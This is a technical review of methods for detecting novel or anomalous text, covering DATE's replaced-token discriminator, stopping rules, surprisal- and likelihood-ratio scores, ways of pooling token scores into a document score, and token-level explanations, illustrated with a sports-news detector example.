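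Mai and colleagues instead started with BERT, a pretrained model, and fine-tuned it by continuing its training on the familiar text. They used its loss as the anomaly score. Their models beat DATE, particularly when the familiar text covered several classes. They also detected anomalies better than BERT without fine-tuning.

This could work even if Manolache and colleagues are right about prior knowledge. For example, fine-tuning might lower BERT's average loss from 2.4 to 1.7 on sports news, but only from 2.3 to 2.1 on court reports. The loss on court reports was already low before fine-tuning, but afterwards most court reports have a higher loss than most sports reports, which raises the AUROC. Prior knowledge of novel text does no harm as long as fine-tuning lowers the loss much more on familiar text.

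The results of Mai and colleagues are good evidence that a detector can work well from a pretrained start, but weaker evidence that pretraining is why their detector beat DATE. Their BERT model, with twelve layers and vectors of 768 numbers, is much larger than DATE's discriminator, and the two methods also use different pretext tasks and scores. A fair test would train the same network on the same task twice, once from pretrained weights and once from random ones.

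Whether to start from pretrained weights may well depend on how much familiar text there is. AG News has plenty for each topic, but the subjects in 20 Newsgroups have between 577 and about 2,860 training texts, and one class in the Reuters news collection that Mai and colleagues used has 108. A model that starts from random weights has to learn both how English works and what is particular to the class from those few texts.

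Kim and Kim's 2026 experiments provide indirect evidence about pretraining, since they used images and tables rather than text. They used pretrained models to turn images and table rows into vectors, then trained autoencoder-style detectors on the vectors instead of the raw data. Combined with a smoother start to training, this raised the average result over 47 tabular datasets and helped on two image collections. The gain was especially large on CIFAR-10, even though the pretrained image model had presumably learned from many pictures like the novel ones. The combination didn't help on a third collection, photographs of house numbers, which Kim and Kim attribute to the pretrained vectors not grouping the familiar images tightly enough.

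They also tested on a collection of 57 datasets that includes text, but there the detectors they started from already used pretrained vectors, so the comparison doesn't isolate what pretraining adds for text. Their theorem shows an advantage for starting weights that fit the familiar clusters well, but it doesn't cover weights that fit the novel items equally well, which is the case Manolache and colleagues worry about.

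On balance, the evidence favours starting from a pretrained model and fine-tuning it, especially for an archive of a few thousand texts or fewer. The argument for starting from random weights is untested, and the one comparison on text went against it, although other differences could explain the result.

### When to stop

Longer training can make a detector worse. When Manolache and colleagues trained DATE on token judgements alone, its AUROC eventually dropped steeply. When they added mask-pattern classification, the AUROC held steady or rose but never fell. The training data was clean, so the drop can't have come from memorising novel texts. A likelier explanation, though they didn't test it, is that the model first learned which words suit sports news and then became good at spotting random words in any English text. It would then also classify the words of an ordinary court report as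 original.

The owner of the sports detector couldn't see this happen without texts labelled as novel. Recipes could serve as those texts, but the best point to stop training for detecting recipes may be the wrong one for detecting court reports.

Mai and colleagues used a stopping rule that needs no novel texts. They set aside some familiar text and stopped training when the loss on it no longer improved, or after 30,000 steps at most. This guards against memorising the training texts, but it can't detect the failure described above. For example, if the loss is 0.30 on held-out sports news and 0.50 on court reports at one point, and 0.20 and 0.21 later on, the rule selects the later model, even though its losses on the two kinds of text are almost the same. Mai and colleagues didn't compare their rule with other stopping points, so their good results don't show how much it helped or hurt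 detection.

Huang and colleagues designed a rule for contaminated data that looks at how unevenly the loss is spread over the items. It divides each item's loss by the total, which gives shares uᵢ that add up to 1, and computes their entropy:

H = −Σ uᵢ log uᵢ

The entropy is highest when all the shares are equal, and it falls when a few items account for much of the loss. Here is how it might develop for nine sports reports and one court report:

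| Stage | Loss on each sports report | Loss on the court report | Average loss | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.30 |
| Middle | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 2.06 |
| Late | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.18 | 2.23 |

The average loss falls throughout training, but the entropy falls and then rises again as the model starts to memorise the court report. The stopping rule computes the entropy on a random sample of the training data after every update. It ends the run when a set number of updates pass without a reasonably steady further decline, and keeps the weights from the point where the entropy was lowest.

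Entropy and AUROC are only loosely linked. In the late stage of this example, the court report still has the highest loss, so the ranking is perfect even though the entropy has risen. Huang and colleagues assume inlier priority and prove only that a rising AUROC makes a fall in entropy more likely. Across 47 tabular datasets, the two were strongly negatively correlated in more than half, and weakly or even positively correlated in the rest. The stopping rule still raised an autoencoder's average AUROC from 74.1 to 76.8, while using less than 8% of the usual training time on average.

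Zhang and colleagues instead use gradients to decide when to stop training. After each epoch, they treat the items with the smallest gradients as probably normal and those with the largest as probably anomalous. For each group, they divide the length of the summed gradients by the sum of the individual gradients' lengths. The result is 1 if the gradients all point the same way and 0 if they cancel out completely. They stop training when the probably normal group no longer scores clearly higher than the other group, or when the gap stops growing. If the two groups' gradients already point in very different directions at the start, they keep the untrained network.

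| Average AUROC over 47 tabular datasets | Full training | Entropy rule | Gradient rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep SVDD | 50.2 | 51.0 | 64.8 |
| Autoencoder | 75.8 | 76.9 | 77.5 |
| RDP | 74.2 | 74.4 | 74.7 |
| Variational autoencoder | 74.6 | 74.6 | 74.7 |

In Zhang and colleagues' own runs, the entropy rule improved the autoencoder's score by only 1.1 points, compared with the 2.7 that the rule's inventors reported. The gradient rule helped Deep SVDD a lot, since that method did no better than guessing after full training. It barely helped RDP and the variational autoencoder, which constrain their internal vectors more tightly and seldom got worse with longer training.

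None of these papers tests either rule on text. Both 2024 papers use tabular data, and the 2023 paper on the entropy rule uses tabular data and images. The rules also don't match DATE's problem, because they rely on signs that a model has begun to fit anomalies in its training data, and a clean sports archive contains none. In Huang and colleagues' examples, an autoencoder trained on clean data improved until it levelled off, whereas DATE's token-only version got worse on clean data.

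The entropy rule might still work if the owner trained on the clean archive but computed the entropy on recent incoming texts, which probably include a few novel ones, and watched for the point where it starts to rise. Until someone tries this on text, training DATE on both tasks is safer, because its AUROC didn't fall in the AG News runs that used both.

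## Turning the model's predictions into an anomaly score

DATE's discriminator gives each news item one probability per token and one per mask pattern, but the owner of the sports detector needs a single number. In DATE's ablation, the formula used to compute that number affected performance more than anything else tested. Changing only the formula, Manolache and colleagues got an average AUROC of 72.4 with one and 90.0 with another.

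### Four scores from one discriminator

The candidate scores come from Wang and colleagues' E3Outlier, and DATE adapts one of them to text. In the table, Pₖ(x) is the probability the discriminator gives to answer k for text x, x̃ₖ is the text after corruption with pattern k, and Oᵢ(x) is the probability that token i is original. There are K patterns and T tokens. A pass is one run of a text through the network.

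| Score (higher means more novel) | Formula | Passes | AUROC, AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | 1 − maxₖ Pₖ(x) | 1 per version of the text | 72.4 |
| Entropy | −Σₖ Pₖ(x) log Pₖ(x) | 1 per version of the text | 73.1 |
| Pseudo-label, corrupted copies | 1 − (1/K) Σₖ Pₖ(x̃ₖ) | K | not reported |
| DATE's shortcut | 1 − (1/T) Σᵢ Oᵢ(x) | 1 | 90.0 |

Papers usually list the second score as negative entropy, because they orient it so that higher means more familiar.

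Maximum probability and entropy measure how confident the discriminator is, regardless of whether it judges a word to be original or replaced. Suppose it gives two words of a sentence probabilities of 0.97 and 0.95 of being original, and gives the third, "verdict", only 0.03. The shortcut averages these to 0.65, for an anomaly score of 0.35. Maximum probability treats the 0.03 as 97% confidence that "verdict" is a replacement, so the average rises to 0.96 and the anomaly score falls to 0.04. A harmless sentence with probabilities of 0.97, 0.95 and 0.75 scores 0.11 under both formulas, so maximum probability ranks it as more anomalous than the sentence with "verdict".

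This may explain the gap of 17 points, but the paper doesn't specify whether the two confidence scores used the token probabilities or the pattern probabilities. The two scores nearly tied, which would fit the token probabilities. With only two possible answers, both scores depend only on the distance from 0.5, so they rank single tokens identically. Manolache and colleagues explain the gap differently. They say that the confidence scores compensate for ambiguous tasks and that their own task has little ambiguity.

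To compute the pseudo-label score, the program corrupts the new item with each of the 50 patterns in turn and records the probability that the discriminator gives to the pattern used. At DATE's speed of 0.005 seconds per text, the 7,600 held-out items of AG News take 38 seconds with one pass each and about 32 minutes with 50, if the copies run one after another. The score may also miss anomalies. A few correct word judgements are enough to identify a pattern, so the discriminator may well find the right one even in an out-of-distribution text such as a court report.

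DATE's shortcut is to feed in the uncorrupted text once and average the token probabilities. Because each token has its own value, an editor can also see which words raised the score. In an item about deadly floods in Panama, for example, the science detector marked the words for natural events. The shortcut is faster, but the paper doesn't show whether it is more accurate, because the ablation includes no result for the full system with corrupted copies.

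The shortcut also creates a mismatch, because the discriminator trains on corrupted text and then scores clean text. After training on text in which half the words are wrong, it will underestimate the probability that the words in even an uncorrupted match report are original. This does no harm if it lowers all scores equally. But clean context may also raise the scores of novel text, since "judge" looks more plausible beside an intact "bankruptcy court". Indirect evidence suggests that the mismatch has little effect. Masking only 15% of the tokens makes the training text much closer to clean text, yet it changed the AUROC by only half a point.

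### What replaced-token detection measures

ELECTRA's formula for an ideal discriminator becomes simpler when the program replaces half of the tokens with words drawn uniformly from a vocabulary of V. A word whose probability in its context is p then appears with probability p if the token is original, and 1/V if it is a replacement. Both cases are equally likely beforehand, so by Bayes' rule the probability that the word is original is

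O = p / (p + 1/V)

This leaves out a negligible factor of 1 + 1/V, which covers replacements that happen to match the original word. If the program replaces 15% of the tokens instead, the two cases get weights of 0.85 and 0.15. For V = 30,000, this gives:

| Probability p of the word | Surprisal, −ln p | O, half replaced | O, 15% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.001 | 6.9 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
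| 0.0001 | 9.2 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| 0.00001 | 11.5 | 0.23 | 0.63 |
| 0.000001 | 13.8 | 0.03 | 0.15 |

The output saturates for any reasonably likely word, so the outputs for a word with a one-in-ten chance and a word with a one-in-a-thousand chance differ by only 0.03. It is also nearly saturated at the other end for words with a chance below one in a million. DATE's score therefore approximates the share of words that are less likely in their place than they would be in a random draw from the vocabulary.

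A count and an average surprisal can rank texts in opposite orders. For example, every token in a 20-token match report full of players' names might have a probability of 0.001, while another 20-token text has 18 tokens with a probability of 0.1 and two with a probability of one in a million. The match report has the higher average surprisal, 6.9 against 3.5, but the lower DATE score, 0.03 against 0.10, because none of its words is implausible. Saturation helps in this case, but it hurts when novel text differs from familiar text only in how it combines plausible words.

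An owner who wants the unsaturated value can recover it without retraining. With half the tokens replaced, the log-odds of the output are

ln(O / (1 − O)) = ln p + ln V

and ln V is a constant, so averaging the log-odds over the text amounts to averaging the log-probabilities. The ablation doesn't include this version. It could easily do worse in practice, since it gives a lot of weight to small errors in outputs near 0 or 1.

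With a learned generator, 1/V is replaced by q, the generator's own probability for the word. The ideal output is then p / (p + q), and its log-odds, ln p − ln q, compare two models of the same familiar text. With a perfect generator, the output for "verdict" would therefore be 0.50, because q would be as low as p.

The researchers who built ELECTRA took this up in a second paper. Clark, Luong and colleagues (2020), in *Pre-Training Transformers as Energy-Based Cloze Models*, describe a model called Electric that receives q as a known quantity. For each token, the network outputs an energy E, which stands for −ln p, and the probability that the token is original follows from the formula:

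n·exp(−E) / (n·exp(−E) + k·q)

Here k is the number of replaced tokens and n is the number left unchanged. Since the formula already contains q, the network only has to learn p. The average energy is then an anomaly score that takes one pass to compute, uses context from both sides and doesn't saturate.

Clark and colleagues tested Electric on speech recognition, using it to pick the most plausible of 100 candidate transcriptions. Electric reduced the word error rate on clear recordings from 7.26% to 5.65%. BERT, trained on the same text, reached 5.41% but needed one pass per token. This is good evidence that a single pass can produce usable probabilities, though the test did not involve detecting novel text.

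With uniform replacements, q is constant, so DATE's discriminator is already close to an Electric model. The main difference is that DATE damages the context more. Electric's training replaces many tokens at once, on the assumption that this barely changes the probabilities of the rest. Clark and colleagues defend this assumption on the grounds that they replace only 15% of the tokens, and with realistic words. DATE replaces half, with random words, so its p is the probability of a word in a heavily corrupted context, where the general subject may still be recognisable but the exact sentence is not.

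### Hiding words and measuring the loss

A model trained on masked-token prediction needs no such derivation, because its loss is already a surprisal. Mai and colleagues mask 15% of a new text's tokens at random, as in training, and use the average loss on them as the anomaly score:

−(1/M) Σ ln P(xᵢ | visible tokens)

The sum covers the M masked tokens. Computing it takes one pass, but the score of a 30-word text then depends on about five words. If only three of the 30 words identify the text as a court report, a mask over five random positions misses all three 57% of the time. Scoring the same text again with a new random mask can also give quite a different result. One remedy is to divide the tokens into seven groups and mask one group at a time, which counts every word once and takes only seven passes.

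The thorough version masks one token at a time. Salazar, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Masked Language Model Scoring*, studied the resulting sum, which they call the pseudo-log-likelihood:

PLL(x) = Σᵢ ln P(xᵢ | all other tokens)

Its negative, divided by the number of tokens, serves as an anomaly score. Scoring takes one pass per token, so a 20 Newsgroups post at DATE's limit of 498 tokens needs 498 passes. The copies can run in parallel, but this doesn't reduce the total computation.

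Physicists now use this score on much shorter sequences. In *Masked-Token Prediction for Anomaly Detection at the Large Hadron Collider*, Visive, Ruiz de Austri and colleagues (2026) turn each particle collision into a sequence of tokens for up to 18 objects and train a two-layer network on ordinary collisions only. To score a collision, they mask each token in turn and average the losses. They also mask one token per collision in training, so their model trains and scores under the same conditions. How they divided the measurements into tokens strongly affected the results.

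Salazar and colleagues tried two ways of avoiding the repeated passes. They first gave BERT the text without any masks. In the same speech test, on development recordings, this gave an error rate of 5.79%, compared with 4.37% for proper masking and 7.17% without any language model. They suspect that it worked at all because BERT's training leaves some of the selected tokens unmasked, either unchanged or replaced by a random word. They also trained a copy of BERT to predict the whole sum in one pass, which gave an error rate of 4.61%.

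That second method is risky for a novelty detector. The copy would learn to predict the scores of sports texts, which are nearly all low, but nothing in its training would teach it to predict the high score of a court report.

### Rare words in several pieces

When a word is split into several tokens, masking them one at a time makes each piece easy to predict, even if the word as a whole is very surprising. In DATE's item about the airline workers, the tokens for "reconsider" are "rec", "##ons" and "##ider". When the program masks "rec", the other two pieces stay visible and leave hardly any other possibility. Novel text probably contains more of these split words than familiar text, so the error tends to make novel text look familiar.

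Kauf and Ivanova (2023), in *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring*, compare two repairs. One masks the target piece together with all later pieces of the same word. The other masks the whole word whichever piece is the target. Some invented probabilities for "reconsider" show the difference:

| Masking | "rec" | "##ons" | "##ider" | Total surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target piece only | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.2 |
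| Target and later pieces | 0.0005 | 0.30 | 0.99 | 8.8 |
| Whole word | 0.0005 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 20.7 |

The second row gives the probability of guessing the word piece by piece, from left to right. The method in the third row is too harsh because it hides "rec" while the model predicts "##ons", which penalises the word three times for being rare.

Kauf and Ivanova tested the repairs on 782 pairs of short sentences in which BERT splits 19.6% of the words. With the original method, sentences with more tokens tended to have lower total surprisal, although adding tokens should raise the sum. Both repairs corrected this. Masking the target and the later pieces of the same word also gave the best match with word frequency and with the scores of GPT-2, a left-to-right model. The problem is smaller in ordinary prose, since BERT splits only about 8% of the words in two larger collections. There is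 no reason to use the original method, since the preferred repair also needs one pass per token.

Random masking has the same flaw in a weaker form. At a masking rate of 15%, both other pieces of a three-piece word remain visible about 72% of the time. DATE's shortcut leaves every piece visible, so the pieces can also make one another look normal to the model. The effect should be smaller in a detector trained from random weights on sports news, because "reconsider" rarely or never appears in that text and the detector has had little chance to learn that its pieces belong together.

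### Left-to-right perplexity

Left-to-right models such as GPT-2 predict each token from the earlier ones only. Perplexity is the exponential of their average surprisal:

exp(−(1/T) Σᵢ ln P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁))

A left-to-right model such as GPT-2 gives all T predictions in a single pass, and their product is a true probability for the whole text. The pseudo-log-likelihood doesn't correspond to a true probability because it counts the connection between two words twice. Salazar and colleagues illustrate this with "San Francisco". GPT-2 gives the name a log-probability of −8.7, of which −7.7 is for "San", because almost anything could have come first. RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, gives it a pseudo-log-likelihood of −1.0, because each word makes the other easy to predict.

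For a detector, the difference between masked and left-to-right models matters most with set phrases. A pretrained masked model can restore either half of "habeas corpus" from the other, so the phrase adds little to the anomaly score of a court report. A left-to-right model has to predict "habeas" from the preceding words alone, and after fine-tuning on sports news it should assign the word a low probability.

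GPT-2's surprisal is highest for the first word and falls as the context grows, so a headline tends to have a higher perplexity than a full article on the same match. The owner should therefore compare texts of similar length. BERT's surprisal is roughly level across a sentence, but the case-sensitive version gave a spike at the first word of sentences written entirely in lower case. A change in how a program cleans the text can therefore make familiar text look novel.

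Mai and colleagues fine-tuned BERT for both kinds of prediction. Which one works better depends on what makes the text novel. For example, the left-to-right version was much better at detecting shuffled words.

### Simple text and familiar text

All the surprisal scores measure how predictable a text is, but an unfamiliar text can also be predictable if it is simple. For example, "The hearing will take place on Tuesday" may be easier for a model trained on sports text to predict than a match report with 15 surnames.

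Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found an extreme case in images. They trained a model on small pictures of clothes and used low likelihood as the sign of novelty. When the novel images were handwritten digits, the AUROC was 8.9, meaning that the digit had the higher likelihood in about 91% of digit-clothing pairs. The likelihood mostly followed the number of black pixels (correlation 0.85), and digits have more black around them. In a second experiment, with bacterial DNA, the likelihood depended heavily on the proportion of the letters G and C, and the AUROC was 62.6.

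Their correction uses a second model, called the background model, which they train on the same data after replacing some of the pixels or letters at random. The corruption destroys specific patterns but leaves general statistics largely intact. The score is the difference between the two log-likelihoods:

LLR(x) = ln p(x) − ln p₀(x)

Here p comes from the ordinary model and p₀ from the background model, and a low value indicates novelty. If both models predict the general features equally well, those features cancel. Here is how this might work for text, with invented averages per word:

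| | Sports model, ln p | Background model, ln p₀ | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court notice in plain words | −3.0 | −3.2 | 0.2 |
| Match report full of names | −5.0 | −7.0 | 2.0 |

Likelihood alone ranks the match report as the more novel of the two texts, but the sports model predicts it much better than a model that has learned only general features, so the difference between the two models' likelihoods clearly ranks it as the more familiar.

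The correction raised the AUROC from 8.9 to 99.4 for the clothes and from 62.6 to 75.5 for the bacteria. Ren and colleagues used other novel data to choose the amount of corruption and the strength of a limit on the model's weights. In the one-class setting, an owner would have to simulate such data, which Ren and colleagues also describe as workable.

Gangal, Arora and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios and Generative Classifiers for Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection*, brought the method to text. Their familiar texts were short requests to a digital assistant. In one test, based on a collection called SNIPS, the novel requests belonged to categories left out of training. In the other, ROSTD, people wrote new requests that the assistant couldn't handle. To train the background model, they replaced half of the words in three different ways:

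| AUROC | SNIPS | ROSTD |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood alone | 81.7 | 95.4 |
| Ratio, all words equally likely as replacements | 90.0 | 94.7 |
| Ratio, replacements by word frequency | 94.0 | 93.6 |
| Ratio, replacements by square root of frequency | 92.7 | 96.4 |

Gangal and colleagues write that the ratio always beat the plain likelihood, but in their AUROC results on ROSTD, it did not for two of the three noise types. With frequency-based replacements, which worked best on SNIPS, the false-positive figure on ROSTD also rose from 18.9% to 42.2% at a threshold that catches 95% of the novel requests. Square-root replacements improved the AUROC on both datasets, so they are the safest default.

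The mixed results fit an objection in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) that the ratio needs two extra settings and two models that capture the background equally well. The paper proposes correcting for the complexity of each input instead, which doesn't require a second model. Another option is to estimate likelihood from a pretrained network's vectors rather than from raw data such as pixels. *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* (2025) reports that this works well for images.

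Ren and colleagues tested a baseline that bears directly on DATE. They trained a classifier to distinguish original inputs from randomly corrupted ones and used its log-odds as the score. With equal numbers of both, an ideal classifier's log-odds are ln p(x) − ln p₀(x), the same quantity as the likelihood ratio. Yet the classifier scored 45.5 on the images, compared with 99.4 for the ratio, and 63.5 on the bacteria. Ren and colleagues suggest that features that help detect corruption may not help detect novel inputs.

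The formula for O has the same limitation, because it holds only for familiar text and corrupted familiar text, and a court report is neither. DATE's results on AG News show that the output still works well enough on such text. It may help that DATE makes a separate prediction for each word, and that a random word from a vocabulary of 30,000 is much easier to recognise as wrong than a random letter out of four.

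### Scores from diffusion language models

Masked diffusion language models combine masking and likelihood. They train on texts with anywhere from almost none to all of the tokens masked, and they generate text by filling in a row of masks. A detector can therefore use these models at any masking rate, whereas BERT was trained only at 15%.

Zhang, Liang and Xie (2026), in *Masked Diffusion Modeling for Anomaly Detection*, train such a model on familiar data only. Their method, MaskDiff-AD, masks a new text at L different rates, draws K random masks at each rate, and averages the loss per masked token over all L × K copies. Ten rates with ten masks each require 100 passes through the model, but no text generation. They report competitive results on four text collections from NLP-ADBench, but their main result, the best average rank, comes from a comparison with twelve methods for tabular data.

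For continuous data, an earlier method estimates how much noise an input contains and treats a high estimate as a sign of novelty. This is useless with masks, because the number of mask symbols shows the amount of corruption, and every clean text has none, novel or not. DATE avoids this problem by filling the masks with words before the discriminator receives the text.

MaskDiff-AD's average is closely related to likelihood. *Large Language Diffusion Models* (2025), which introduced the LLaDA model, estimates a text's log-likelihood by masking a randomly chosen number of tokens, from one to all of them, and multiplying their average log-probability by the text's length. If MaskDiff-AD's masking rates are spread evenly over the whole range, its score is approximately the negative of this estimate divided by the text's length.

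*On Masked Pre-training and the Marginal Likelihood* (2023) proves that the expected log-probabilities, summed over all mask sizes, equal the log-likelihood if the model's predictions are consistent with one another. A real network's predictions aren't quite consistent, because filling in the words in a different order gives a different probability for the text. The average log-probability over orders is then only a lower bound on the log-likelihood, as *DUEL* (2026) explains. *DUEL* gets an exact value by fixing a rule for which position to fill next, replaying the process with the true words and adding up their log-probabilities.

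A more exact likelihood doesn't separate simple text from familiar text, so MaskDiff-AD probably shares the weakness that Ren and colleagues found. A ratio could correct it here too. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) computes one from masked diffusion by comparing how well a model restores a text under the label "safe" and under the label "unsafe", which requires labelled examples of both. For the sports detector, a second diffusion model trained on corrupted sports news could replace the second label, but neither paper tests this.

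Averaging the loss over masking rates may also discard information. In *Rate-Resolved Text Evaluation with Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) keep a separate loss for each of ten bands of rates and use these losses to judge the quality of summaries. They found that combining the losses with another language model's scores raised the correlation with human ratings of relevance from 0.31 to 0.35. They suggest that losses at low rates measure how well a word fits its neighbours, and losses at high rates measure how well it fits the text as a whole.

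If this holds for novelty, low masking rates would contribute little to the sports detector, because "on Tuesday" is easy to restore in any news item when the surrounding words are visible. With 90% of the words hidden, the model must predict them mostly from what sports news usually contains, so a court report should stand out more. The detector's owner could check this with little extra work by recording MaskDiff-AD's loss at each rate before averaging.

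## Combining word scores into one score for a document

DATE's score, the masked-token loss and perplexity all start with one value per token, then average the values over the text. An average gives every token the same weight, so a few very strange words count for little. Suppose a 30-token item of sports news contains a three-word phrase from a court ruling. The discriminator gives each of these three words a probability of 0.03 of being original, and each of the other 27 a probability of 0.97. The average is

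(27 × 0.97 + 3 × 0.03) / 30 = 0.876

If every word in a harmless report on a less common sport gets 0.87, the average is also 0.87, and DATE ranks the report as slightly more novel than the item with the court phrase.

Manolache and colleagues designed the score for inputs that are familiar or novel as a whole. A court report in AG News, for example, stays on one subject throughout, and averaging over all its tokens evens out chance errors on single words. The average is a poor choice when only part of a document is novel, as in a sports newsletter that ends with an advertisement for a law firm, because the scores for the sports text can outweigh those for the advertisement.

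### Means, maximums, top scores and windows

There are three common alternatives to the mean. The maximum keeps only the highest token score, and top-k averages the k highest. A windowed score averages each run of δ consecutive tokens and keeps the highest of these averages:

maxᵢ (1/δ) (sᵢ + sᵢ₊₁ + … + sᵢ₊δ₋₁)

Here sᵢ is the anomaly score of token i. *On the Fallacy of Global Token Perplexity in Spoken Language Model Evaluation* (2026) uses this formula, with surprisal as the token score, to detect sudden breaks in speech.

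The rules can rank the same texts very differently. The texts in this table are invented, and each has 30 tokens. A token's anomaly score is 1 minus the probability that it is original. Ordinary words in the first three texts score 0.03.

| | Mean | Maximum | Top 3 | Window of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match report with a three-word court phrase | 0.12 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.59 |
| Match report with three rare surnames, far apart | 0.12 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.22 |
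| Match report with one misspelt name | 0.06 | 0.98 | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| Report on a less common sport, 0.13 throughout | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Court report in plain words, 0.25 throughout | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The mean detects the court report but misses the court phrase. The maximum ranks the report with the misspelt name first and the court report below all three match reports. Top-3 is less affected by the misspelling, but it doesn't separate the court phrase from the scattered surnames. The window does separate them, because the court words appear together, and it is the only rule here that ranks both novel texts above all the harmless ones. This result depends on the window's length. With a window of three tokens, the court report would fall below the reports with the surnames and the misspelling, and a window of 30 is the same as the mean.

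The maximum also grows with the length of the text. If one familiar token in 1,000 gets a very high score by chance, about 2% of 20-token texts will contain such a token, compared with 39% of texts at DATE's limit of 498 tokens for 20 Newsgroups. Maximum scores are therefore comparable only between texts of similar length. Using a fixed percentage of the tokens rather than a fixed number reduces the problem.

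In *X-SPUR*, Kim and Jeong (2026) tried two such percentages on data traffic inside cars. They trained a left-to-right model on normal traffic and scored short stretches of it by the highest 3% and the highest 5% of token surprisals. Forged clock signals stood out at 5% but barely at 3%, while attacks that changed only a few fields were slightly clearer at 3%. After adjusting both scores for the type of traffic, they kept whichever deviated more from normal. This raised the overall AUROC only from 99.86 to 99.87.

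Averaging over neighbouring stretches made a much bigger difference for forged video frames, the hardest attack to detect. The detector missed 97% of the affected stretches without averaging and 16% when it averaged over 63 stretches. Widening the average to 127 stretches lowered the overall AUROC to 99.24. Kim and Jeong chose the width of 63 by its AUROC, which requires labelled attacks and so can't be done in the one-class setting.

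Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested windows on language models that reason step by step. In *Deep Think with Confidence*, they generated 512 solutions to each problem and chose the answer by a vote among them. They argue that a solution's average confidence can hide a breakdown in the middle, so they also scored each solution by the least confident tenth of its windows. Accuracy on one set of competition problems rose from 69.9% with the mean to 79.5% with the windows, but on a set of science questions it fell from 72.5% to 70.6%. The windowed version also discarded nine tenths of the solutions before the vote, and when it discarded only one tenth, the gain on the competition problems vanished. These results are therefore poor evidence that windows beat the mean.

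*Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) tested the same measure with different window lengths. As the windows grew, the measure first got worse at separating right from wrong solutions, then improved. Someone who tries only two or three lengths could easily miss the best one.

### Combining sentences by how unusual they are

Another approach is to score whole sentences and ask whether a document has more unusual ones than chance would produce. Kashtan and Kipnis (2023), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach for Detecting Edits in AI-Generated Text*, use this to find a few human edits in an article written by a language model. They compute each sentence's average surprisal, then its p-value, which is the share of unedited sentences of the same length with a surprisal at least as high. Then they sort the n p-values from lowest to highest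 and compute, for each position j,

HCⱼ = √n × (j/n − pⱼ) / √((j/n)(1 − j/n))

The document's score, called Higher Criticism, is the largest value the formula gives over the lowest quarter of the p-values. If 6 of 40 sentences have p-values of 0.05 or less, compared with the two expected by chance, the formula gives about 1.8 for j = 6. The suspected edits are the sentences with the lowest p-values, up to and including the one where the formula gives its largest value.

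Higher Criticism (HC) is suited to detecting a few odd sentences in unknown places. When many sentences are each slightly odd, Kashtan and Kipnis suggest Fisher's method, which adds up −2 ln p over all sentences. If each of 100 sentences has a p-value of 0.3, every HC value over the lowest quarter of p-values is negative, so Higher Criticism does not flag the document. Fisher's sum is 241, compared with an expected 200 and a standard deviation of 20 if the sentences are independent.

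This approach suits the one-class setting well because the p-values can be computed from familiar text alone, such as held-out sports news for the sports detector. Neighbouring sentences are rarely independent, so Kashtan and Kipnis recommend setting the alarm level from complete unedited documents where possible. They also found surprisal useless for sentences of about ten tokens or fewer, including many headlines.

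### Whether the marked words explain the alarm

Token scores are also meant to explain why a detector flagged a text. They do this in part, because each word's contribution to an average can be calculated exactly, but the highest-scoring words aren't necessarily the ones that make the text novel.

Manolache and colleagues support it with nine coloured examples, six novel and three familiar. In an item about jailed Hong Kong democrats, for instance, the sports detector marked the political words. But the business detector also marked a few words in a familiar item about job cuts at Motorola. Nobody had decided beforehand which words the detectors should mark, so the examples can't show how often the marks are wrong. When a text is novel as a whole, there may be no correct set of words to mark. A court report, for example, is a court report because of its combination of words, which includes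 "on Tuesday" as well as "bankruptcy".

Readers also can't tell from a high score, or from a single colour for each word, whether the word is rare, ungrammatical, wrong in meaning or contrary to common sense. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *How is BERT surprised?*, looked for signs of anomaly in the inner layers of three language models. In the lower layers, surprisal mostly followed how rare a word was. In RoBERTa, grammatical errors raised it at earlier layers than errors of meaning did, and violations of common sense didn't raise it at any intermediate layer.

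The colours can still help to find faults in a detector. In *X-WAD*, Bitussi and Doriguzzi-Corin (2026) trained a masked model and a left-to-right model on normal web requests. The masked model missed 24.0% of attacks and the left-to-right model missed 14.8%. In one missed request, a command to read the server's password file had hardly any colour, so Bitussi and Doriguzzi-Corin searched the requests labelled as normal. They found similar attacks there and estimated that about 13.8% of the dataset was mislabelled.

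After they corrected the labels and retrained the models, the misses fell to 3.0% and 2.1%. The corrections also changed which requests counted as attacks in the test, so the figures before and after aren't strictly comparable. The colours were still imprecise. The masked model left part of the password command unmarked, while the left-to-right model marked all of it and some harmless text.

Properly testing whether a detector can locate abnormal words requires texts in which people have marked those words beforehand. It also requires familiar texts, to count how many words the detector marks wrongly, and a simple baseline for comparison, such as marking the rarest words. Even then, the correct answer can be debatable. In "a social issues", the mistake could be "a" or "issues".

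*Oddballness* (2024) reports a test of this kind on essays with labelled grammar errors. Its score depends on how much more likely the alternatives to a word were, as well as on the word's own probability. On one English collection, it reached 36.4 out of 100 on a measure that gives more weight to avoiding false marks than to finding every error, compared with 34.9 for using the word's probability alone. Both methods had difficulty finding the exact errors, even with a seven-billion-parameter model, which is far larger than DATE's.

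### Tests with labelled words

Cao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Token-Level Text Anomaly Detection*, built three datasets with labels for each word and each document. They trained their detectors on half of the normal documents and no anomalies.

| | Abnormal words | Documents | Abnormal documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text messages | Inserted gibberish, such as "jasdhnjsdb" | 4,518 | 393 |
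| Restaurant reviews | Strongly negative words | 1,100 | 50 |
| Grammar | Grammatical errors | 300 | 30 |

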